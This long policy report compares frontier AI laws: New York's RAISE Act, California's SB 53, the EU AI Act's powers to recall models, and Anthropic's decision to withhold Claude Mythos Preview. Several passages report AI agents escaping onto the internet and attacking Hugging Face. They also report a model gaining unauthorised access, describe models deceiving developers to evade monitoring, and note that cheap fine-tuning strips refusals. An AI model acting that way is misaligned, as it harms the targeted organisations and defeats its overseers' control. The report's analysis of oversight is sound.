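Defining large developers by revenue instead of spending also changed who is covered. A new laboratory that spends $400 million on training and has sold almost nothing would have been a large developer under the passed bill. Under the final law it has only the lighter duties of an ordinary frontier developer: to publish a basic report on each new model, tell the truth about catastrophic risk and report serious incidents. It faces no civil penalty for breaking those duties, because the penalty clauses in both New York and California apply only to large frontier developers.

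Dropping the $100 million minimum avoided one of SB 1047's weaknesses, since a model no longer falls outside the law just because computing has become cheaper. But the threshold of 10²⁶ operations now applies on its own, and it excludes most distilled models and the Anthropic models that Kaplan described. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them.

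New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents but narrowed what counts as one. Under the passed bill, incidents included a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, if the event gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The final law requires that a death, an injury or a catastrophe has already happened, unless the model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

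The new office will collect incident reports and large developers' quarterly summaries of the risks from internal deployment. It can write rules, including further reporting requirements, and must publish an annual report from 2028. It cannot block a release on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The law still contains one outright prohibition. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles licensing, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. A developer that fails to file one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

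### How disclosure can hold back a release

SB 53 came out of the work Newsom commissioned after his veto. He signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that he offered the law in his signing statement as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. New York followed that blueprint and copied most of SB 53's language.

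A developer's own promises can become binding, although neither law specifies which models it may release. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires every large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model's abilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside testers, and how it reviews all this when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house.

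Suppose a developer called Dogwood has revenue of $2 billion. Under its published framework, Dogwood will not release a model that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent until outside testers have spent a month trying and failing to break the model's safeguards. Dogwood trains a new model, finds that it has this ability, and hires the testers, who break the safeguards on the second day.

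If Dogwood released the model anyway, it would breach its own framework, which violates SB 53 even if nobody is harmed. At the time of release, it would also have to publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. If Dogwood reported honestly, the attorney general could compare the report with the framework and see the breach. Writing that the safeguards held would be a materially false statement, which is another violation, as is leaving the assessment out. Unless it changes the framework, Dogwood's easiest lawful course is to hold the model back and repair the safeguards.

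In one respect this is easier to enforce than a ban on unreasonable risk. The attorney general has to prove only that a company didn't do what it said it would, rather than persuade a judge that a catastrophe was too likely. Unintentional breaches also count, because the law's exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith doesn't cover failures to follow the framework.

SB 53 also protects employees with safety responsibilities who report a violation to the attorney general. These employees may be the only people outside management who know what the testers found. New York's law has no equivalent protection.

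### The developer writes the conditions

Dogwood could also avoid its commitment by changing its framework. Both states require a developer that makes a material change to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer doesn't have to wait before releasing a model, and neither government can reject the justification. Dogwood could delete the month of testing on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and publish the new framework and its justification three weeks later. In February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

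Dogwood could also have avoided the problem by promising less. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" each subject, and a promise to "consider appropriate mitigations" would be almost impossible to break. New York requires slightly more, since the final text in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) says the framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same subjects. New York officials would therefore have a somewhat stronger case against a vague framework, although Morrison Foerster calls the two states' requirements identical.

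A developer that writes strict, specific conditions into its framework risks penalties that a vaguer competitor avoids. Customers, investors and employees may still reward the stricter developer, and a company that weakens its framework has to do so publicly. But those pressures already existed before SB 53, when frameworks were voluntary.

The penalties are too small to change a developer's decision much. A large frontier developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine of $1 million is less than 0.2 percent of that. For Dogwood it is 0.05 percent, and a delay of a few weeks could easily cost the company more than the fine. A public finding that it broke its safety promises would probably also hurt it more.

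### SB 53 in its first year

The first alleged breach of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing the model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Fortune (2026), the dispute was over whether the model had enough autonomy to require extra protective measures under OpenAI's own framework. The Midas Project said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Fortune wrote that penalties could run into the millions, which would require several violations because the statute caps the penalty for each at $1 million. The attorney general's office said only that it was committed to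 enforcing the state's laws.

The dispute shows how disclosure is supposed to work, because an outside group could read a company's rule and challenge a particular release. But the company had written the rule and benefited from its ambiguity.

A more serious case followed in July, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the state's later complaint. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack fell below SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a cyberattack by a model only if the harm amounts to a catastrophe. Wiener, who wrote both California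 bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted the original one.

The bill New York's legislature originally passed would probably have required a report within 72 hours, because the agents acted on their own and OpenAI's controls had failed. The final RAISE Act has almost the same definition of an incident as SB 53. New York's legislators gave up the earlier definition, which was useful and had nothing to do with the ban.

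It's less clear that a release ban would have prevented the attack. OpenAI was testing experimental models, and both SB 1047 and the bill New York's legislature passed exempted evaluation from their bans. SB 1047 did require developers to secure a model before training it and to be able to shut it down, which comes closer to addressing what went wrong.

In late August, OpenAI asked California to add rules to SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). By then, Attorney General Rob Bonta had opened a formal investigation. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

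On 16 November the state sued OpenAI in San Francisco (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI*). The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both far older than SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of deliberately removing safeguards from models under test, missing signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learning of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. No court has yet tested these allegations.

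The choice of the older statutes is significant because they let the state ask for an injunction, which SB 53's penalty clause does not provide for. Neither the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint nor the Hugging Face attack appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, so nobody yet knows how a court would interpret a developer's framework.

### Why the ban went

The main public reason given for dropping New York's ban was to match California. A frontier developer usually offers the same model across the country, so a ban in one state could in practice decide whether the model launches at all. Uniform rules are also cheaper to follow. But matching California explains only part of the amendment. Legislators dropped the ban but still departed from California on paperwork by keeping New York's own reporting deadline, creating its own office and adding a filing that California doesn't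 require.

The amendment's legislative findings, largely taken from SB 53, say that transparency builds trust and that incident reports let the government watch for emerging dangers. They also say that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. The bill as passed would have made it unlawful to release a model without that care.

Supporters of disclosure have a better argument than uniformity. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that states should begin with mandatory transparency because detailed rules cannot keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad policy and waiting too long leaves society exposed. It presents SB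 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design and disclose their own precautions and government checks what they say.

Bailey's point is strong against a law that prescribes particular tests, but much weaker against the clause New York removed, which prescribed none and let the meaning of unreasonable risk change with the technology. The Carnegie argument depends on the checking, and SB 53 gives officials summaries and published documents but no routine right to inspect a model or demand the unredacted test results. The bill New York's legislature passed would have let the attorney general see a developer's full safety protocol on request. Singer and colleagues themselves say that California needs stronger evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents, and that SB 53 should not be the final step.

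Critics think the legislators gave up too much. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of SB 53 to lobbying by the technology industry. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the law requires developers to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. That is a little unfair, since a plan the state can enforce is no longer voluntary in the ordinary sense. But Johnston is right that developers set their own standards. A developer could disclose that its model poses a serious risk of catastrophe, follow a framework that permits the release anyway, and still comply with both laws.

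### The federal challenge to state laws

When New York's Senate voted on the RAISE Act in June 2025, Congress was considering a proposal to block states from enacting and enforcing AI laws. Congress did not pass it. In December, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), directing the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, as the National Law Review notes.

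An executive order cannot repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Congress would have to override them, or a court would have to find that they conflict with federal law or the Constitution. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Both states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own, so a national reporting system would not necessarily conflict with state law.

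Despite the pressure, SB 53 remains in force, and the RAISE Act is still due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted a broadly similar frontier AI law, according to AEI. The main frontier AI bills now before Congress would leave stronger state laws in place.

### A request to halt development altogether

On 12 November 2026, four days before the state sued OpenAI, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models, which no legislature has done. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on company leaders' own warnings that the technology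 could threaten humanity.

Such an order would go well beyond SB 1047 or New York's original bill, both of which let a company train and study a model that it could not release. It would also be hard to win. California's unfair competition law requires private plaintiffs, though not the attorney general, to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, and a warning about future extinction is not such a loss. The plaintiffs must also persuade a judge to forbid an activity that the legislature chose to regulate and allow in SB 53.

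However, SB 53 does not give the companies immunity. Its duties add to existing law and leave existing legal remedies intact, so a developer that fully follows its own framework can still be sued under older law. In early December 2026, the nonprofits' case was about three weeks old and the state's case against OpenAI was slightly newer. Neither was close to judgment.

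## The European Union's AI Act: conditions for market access and the power to recall a model

The European Union has given officials more power over AI models already on sale than California or New York has. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers to assess and reduce the largest risks from their most capable models. It contains no ban like SB 1047's and doesn't make developers wait for a licence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the Act, a model's "provider" is the company that develops it and offers it in the EU under its own name, wherever that company is based.

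### Models with systemic risk

The Act's rules for models start with general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

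Much heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such risk arises from the abilities of the most advanced models and could cause widespread harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples including cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents. Unlike the American bills, the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage.

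The law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main training run begins. The Commission can therefore learn of a model well before its release.

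A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced, since the guidelines say that standard is expected to rise over time. It cannot cite its safeguards as a reason, because under the guidelines a dangerous model behind a good filter still poses systemic risk.

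The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. It can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of 60 independent experts. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has such a mechanism. The EU's rules are better suited than either law to the efficient models that Kaplan described, because the EU threshold covers models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and the Commission can designate smaller ones.

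### Four duties, and no prior approval

Article 55 gives the provider of a model with systemic risk four duties:

- test the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks that may come from its development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
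- protect the model and its hardware adequately against cyberattack

None of these duties requires a provider to get an official's consent before launching a model. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine in the EU without an authorisation, but an AI company that has met its duties can launch a model without waiting for the Commission to reply to its notification. A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before launching a model. The AI Office encourages providers to cooperate informally during training, which gives it a chance to raise objections early.

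The duties can apply to a model that customers never use directly. The guidelines treat internal use as placing a model on the market if the use is essential to a product or service for others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. SB 1047 would have gone further and applied to nearly all internal use of a dangerous model.

Article 55 doesn't specify how much risk is too much. For most large developers, the rule on when to hold a model back comes from a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

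### How the Code decides on a release

Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and works as a procedure:

1. The company writes a framework that explains how it will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and it must look for others. It then describes scenarios in which each could lead to harm.
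3. It analyses each risk by gathering existing evidence, testing the model, working out how the harm could come about, and estimating its likelihood and severity. Independent evaluators normally test the model too.
4. It compares the results with the acceptance criteria in its framework. The criteria must include measurable tiers of risk, defined by the model's abilities, and a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or the safeguards fail.
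5. If every risk is acceptable, the company may proceed. If not, it must take measures such as withholding, restricting or withdrawing the model or adding safeguards, and assess the risks again before it proceeds.
6. It explains its decision in a report to the AI Office, normally by the time it releases the model.

Suppose Dogwood, the developer with $2 billion in revenue, has signed the Code. Its framework has a tier for models that can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Dogwood accepts such a model only if expert testers get past the safeguards in no more than one attempt in 1,000. Its new model reaches this tier, and the testers succeed 40 times in 2,000 attempts, or once in 50, so Dogwood may not release it. Dogwood adds a second filter and repeats the assessment, and the testers succeed only once in 2,000 attempts. Dogwood can now release the model if its other risks are acceptable.

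As under SB 53, the developer chose the limit itself. The Code requires Dogwood to justify its choice, and the AI Office receives a fuller account of the tests than California's officials do. But an official who thinks one success in 1,000 is far too many may first see the evidence on launch day, and will then have to either persuade Dogwood to change course or use the Commission's formal powers.

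### Companies that did not sign

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the Code of Practice. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter in 2025. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported at the time that Meta had refused to sign, and in May 2026 Christoph still considered it the most prominent company outside the Code.

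A company may lawfully refuse to sign the Code, but it still has all the duties in Article 55 and must show that it meets them by other adequate means. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares the company's own measures with those in the Code. They also warn that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories are following the Code, and it may reduce a fine because of commitments they have carried out.

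The difference would matter most in a dispute over a release. If Dogwood released its model after the failed tests, it would break an explicit commitment, which the Commission could cite. A company that had not signed the Code would have made no such commitment, so the Commission would have to show that the company failed to assess and mitigate the risk as Article 55 requires, which leaves much more room for argument.

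### From a request for information to a recall

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal "technical compliance dialogues" about how a provider assesses and reduces risks. If these are insufficient, the AI Office may use its formal powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The Commission can first ask for documents and other information under Article 91. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

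Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping proper documentation. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission can also ask for mitigation, such as stronger safeguards. Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Withdrawal generally means ending further supply, while recall also aims to take back or disable what customers already have. The two are nearly the same for a model on the provider's own servers.

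Recall is subject only to the general condition that any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The clause on recall doesn't repeat the requirement for an evaluation and a serious concern, so the Commission could act on other evidence, such as an incident report, when an evaluation would take too long. But a court would probably expect at least as good a reason for recalling a model as for ordering a new filter.

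The Act uses the word "request", but Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently refuses. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Dogwood could be fined up to $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The same maximum applies to a provider that breaks the Act's other rules on models, withholds information or denies access for an evaluation. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent for the last two, but Article 101 does not contain one.

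The Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the amount. None of these articles lets officials switch off a model themselves, so a provider that expected to earn more than the fine might refuse to comply.

A negotiated restriction is more likely than a forced recall. Before requesting measures, the AI Office can open a structured dialogue, in which the provider may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and close the case. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle investigations without a finding that they broke the rules.

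### The first four months of enforcement

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the original Act provided. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the separate rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It did not change the powers over models, and the Commission's text of 27 July 2026 shows no amendments to Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101. Providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

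The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the Commission did not name the recipients.

Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. In October, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen spoke publicly about requests covering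 security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models.

The Commission's strongest power is to restrict, withdraw or recall models. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could do so "in extreme cases" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December the Commission had not announced a recall or a fine against any model provider.

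The EU relied on negotiation to get access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. By early June OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its newest model, but Anthropic had not (Blockport, *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access*). Anthropic agreed later that month, after the EU had sought access for months (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 10 September Regnier announced that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Approved partners had been using the model since June (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). The Commission had by then held the power to demand access for more than five weeks, but Regnier attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

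Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the summer's incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, which seems to describe the experimental models OpenAI was testing. But Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's life. The Commission has a reasonable case that the Act applies if OpenAI built its experimental versions from a model already on sale in Europe, and a weaker one if they were new models. The guidelines aren't binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

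The AI Office also has few staff for its job. Its evaluation unit had 36 in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post, and urged the office to use its powers more actively.

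### Who is responsible along the chain

A model often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. Suppose Alder, the developer in the SB 1047 examples, offers its model in the EU.

| Role | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Alder trains the model and offers it in the EU | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, plus the four duties in Article 55 |
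| Modifier | Cedar fine-tunes Alder's model | No duties as a model provider unless it changes the model significantly |
| Product builder | Hazel uses the model in a tool that ranks job applicants | The Act's rules for AI systems, which will be strict for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| Deployer | A bank uses Hazel's tool to choose whom to interview | For high-risk systems, following the instructions and having people oversee the results |

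Alder remains responsible for systemic risk. Hazel and the bank have to manage the dangers of their own use of the model, such as unfair rejections, but don't have to check whether it could help someone make a weapon. Article 53 requires Alder to give Hazel enough information to understand the model's abilities and limits. If Alder doesn't, Hazel can complain to the AI Office.

A model can also enter Europe without its developer's consent. Suppose Alder supplies its model only in the United States and clearly forbids its use in the EU. If Hazel buys the model there and sells the hiring tool in Paris, then under the guidelines Hazel is the model's provider. Without that prohibition, Alder would be the provider. A developer can therefore avoid the Act by keeping its model out of Europe, but it has to explicitly forbid use in the EU.

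### The one-third guideline

The Act doesn't specify when a modifier becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes one when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. The practical test is whether the modifier used more than one third of the computation that went into the original model. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3×10²⁵ operations.

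Alder's model took 2×10²⁶ operations to train, so the European threshold is about 6.7×10²⁵. Cedar used 4×10²⁵ operations to fine-tune the model, or 20 percent of the original amount. Cedar would have been a developer under SB 1047 but is not a provider in the EU. Suppose another company, Fir, uses 8×10²⁵ operations, or 40 percent. Fir becomes a provider. Because Alder's model poses systemic risk, the guidelines presume that Fir's does too, so Fir must notify the Commission and carry out all four duties in Article 55. But its basic documentation only has to cover the changes it made.

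If Cedar neither knows nor can estimate how much computation Alder used, the guidelines replace Alder's figure with the relevant legal threshold. The line for becoming a provider is then one third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3×10²⁴) for a model with systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ (about 3.3×10²²) for any other general-purpose model. In this example, the fallback lowers the line by a factor of 20, to well below Cedar's 4×10²⁵ operations, so Cedar would become a provider simply because Alder kept its figure secret.

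Two details prevent easy evasion. If Alder retrains and renames its own model, under the guidelines it is still the same model. If Cedar orders the fine-tuning through Alder's API without holding the weights, the Commission may regard Alder as the one who modified the model.

### Does computation track danger?

A modification can be very dangerous while using far less compute than the threshold for becoming a provider. Suppose Alder has published its weights, and someone fine-tunes the trillion-parameter model to remove its refusals, using 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each. By a standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token, this takes 6×10¹⁸ operations, about a ten-millionth of the threshold. At the price in the SB 1047 example, it costs six dollars. Experiments on open models show that small fine-tuning runs can remove safeguards.

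The general test in the guidelines could still cover this person, because removing a model's refusals can greatly increase its systemic risk. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only if they use more than a third of the original computation, so responsibility for small modifications falls mostly on the original provider. One reason the guidelines give for the one-third threshold is that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how larger modifications will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. The Code also requires safeguards that withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, taking into account how the company distributes the model. A signatory that publishes weights therefore has to plan for the six-dollar attack before release.

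The rule can also burden a harmless project. If Fir spends its 8×10²⁵ operations teaching the model to translate court judgments into all the EU's official languages, it takes on the duties of a frontier developer even though the model is hardly more dangerous than before.

Another weakness is that distilled models can fall below the threshold. Elm, the start-up that copied Alder's abilities for $8 million, would have used about 8×10²⁴ operations at the same price per operation. The guidelines don't count the computation used to train the teacher model, so Elm's total stays below 10²⁵ and the law doesn't presume systemic risk. The Commission could still designate Elm's model, but Elm has no duty to notify anyone, so the Commission would have to find the model first.

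The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for a model's abilities but, like the California report, defends it because companies can estimate it easily. A test based on danger would require every small firm that adapts a model to run expensive evaluations to learn whether the law applied. That is a good reason to use computation to decide which modifiers must file documents. But computation is a poor guide to which modified models are dangerous, and the EU depends on the original provider's precautions to make up for that.

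### The open-source exemption

Article 53 exempts providers of some open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for developers who build products with the models. Those based outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. Providers of these models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

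To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. Under the guidelines, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research or requires a separate agreement from companies with very many users. A licence may still include proportionate limits on uses that seriously endanger public safety.

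The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. Even if Alder published its weights under the most permissive licence, it would still have to document the model, notify the Commission and meet all four duties in Article 55. The Commission could ask Alder to recall the model, but a recall would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

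## Claude Mythos (2026): a developer restricts its own model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and said it did not plan to offer it to the public. No law or official required Anthropic to withhold the model. It could find unknown flaws in widely used software and turn them into working attacks, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that would use it for defence. In June the company released a successor to the public, with filters on the most dangerous subjects, and kept a less restricted version for vetted users. Anthropic published test results, thresholds and access rules, so readers can follow how a company reaches such a decision and how far it relies on its own judgement.

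### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named the access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. Three are large cloud providers (Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services), four make devices, chips or network equipment (Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), and two are security firms (Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike). The others are the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. The terms allowed only cybersecurity work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

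Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before attackers had a model of similar ability. By the time of the announcement, it had used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

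On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the initial group had roughly 50 members, who had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

These figures all concern Mythos Preview, which some reports confuse with later models. Anthropic had ruled out general release only for Mythos Preview itself, although CyberScoop wrote that the company would not release "Mythos-class models" to the general public. Anthropic had said from the start that it hoped to offer equally capable models once it had better safeguards, and it did so on 9 June.

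### Testing for dangerous abilities

Before a model is released, testers must first choose which version to assess. Training produces a series of versions, and Anthropic also keeps a "helpful-only" one without the usual safeguards. If testers used only the finished product, they might mistake a refusal for an inability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document published with Mythos Preview, therefore reports the highest score that any version reached on the automated biology tests. The slower trials with human participants used an early helpful-only version, which had done about as well on the automated tests as the released model.

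The tests cover biology and chemistry, autonomy, and hacking. Anthropic has two thresholds for biology. A model reaches the lower one if it can significantly help someone with basic scientific training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it can significantly help a more expert team make a weapon that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic can't measure either ability directly, so it runs several indirect tests and decides for each what result would count as notable.

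| Biology test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| More than a dozen experts rate the model's help from 0 to 4 | Median of 2 for the lower threshold; a third of experts giving 4 for the higher one | Median of 2; nobody gave 4 |
| Twelve biologists use the model to write a protocol for recovering a virus | Fewer than 1.8 critical errors on average, out of a possible 18 | 4.3 errors |
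| The model does two long virology tasks alone | A score above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Ten biologists use the model to plan a biological catastrophe | One credible plan that owes a great deal to the model | None |
| The model predicts and designs the function of RNA sequences | Better than 75 percent of human specialists, then better than the best of them | Passed the first level but not the second |

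The model did well on tasks with a clear score, but biologists who used it still made errors that would have ruined the procedure. The group that used Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6 such errors. The biologists using the new model made fewer, though the groups were small. Experts valued the model for summarising research quickly but complained that it tended to suggest over-complicated plans and rarely challenged a bad idea.

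Anthropic did not combine these results in a formula. It said it was hard to be confident whether the model had crossed the lower threshold, but applied the safeguards for that threshold anyway. It judged that the model had not crossed the higher one. Applying safeguards when a result is uncertain is sensible, because wrongly leaving them out could lead to deaths, while applying them unnecessarily causes some inconvenience.

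The autonomy tests were less informative. A model crosses one of Anthropic's autonomy thresholds if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or roughly double the pace of AI progress by automating research. Mythos Preview beat the top human benchmark on every automated research task, so Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to show that a model was below the threshold, and it turned to less direct evidence. Its index of model abilities had started to rise between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic attributed the faster trend to advances made by human researchers and noted that progress also depends on computing power, so it estimated that the overall speed-up was less than twofold. It concluded that the model had not crossed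 the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

### How well could it hack?

Anthropic's own hacking tests had mostly become too easy as well. Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles from hacking competitions in each of ten attempts. On CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks in which a model must reproduce a known flaw in real software from a description, it succeeded 83 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for Opus 4.6.

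A test on the Firefox browser came closer to a real attack. The testers gave Mythos Preview crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version and asked it to turn one into an exploit, a program that uses a flaw to take control. Opus 4.6 had managed this only twice in several hundred earlier attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably over 250 trials, nearly always with the same two flaws, and it still did better than the older models when the testers removed those two. But the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that confines a successful attack, so these exploits would not by themselves have taken over a user's computer.

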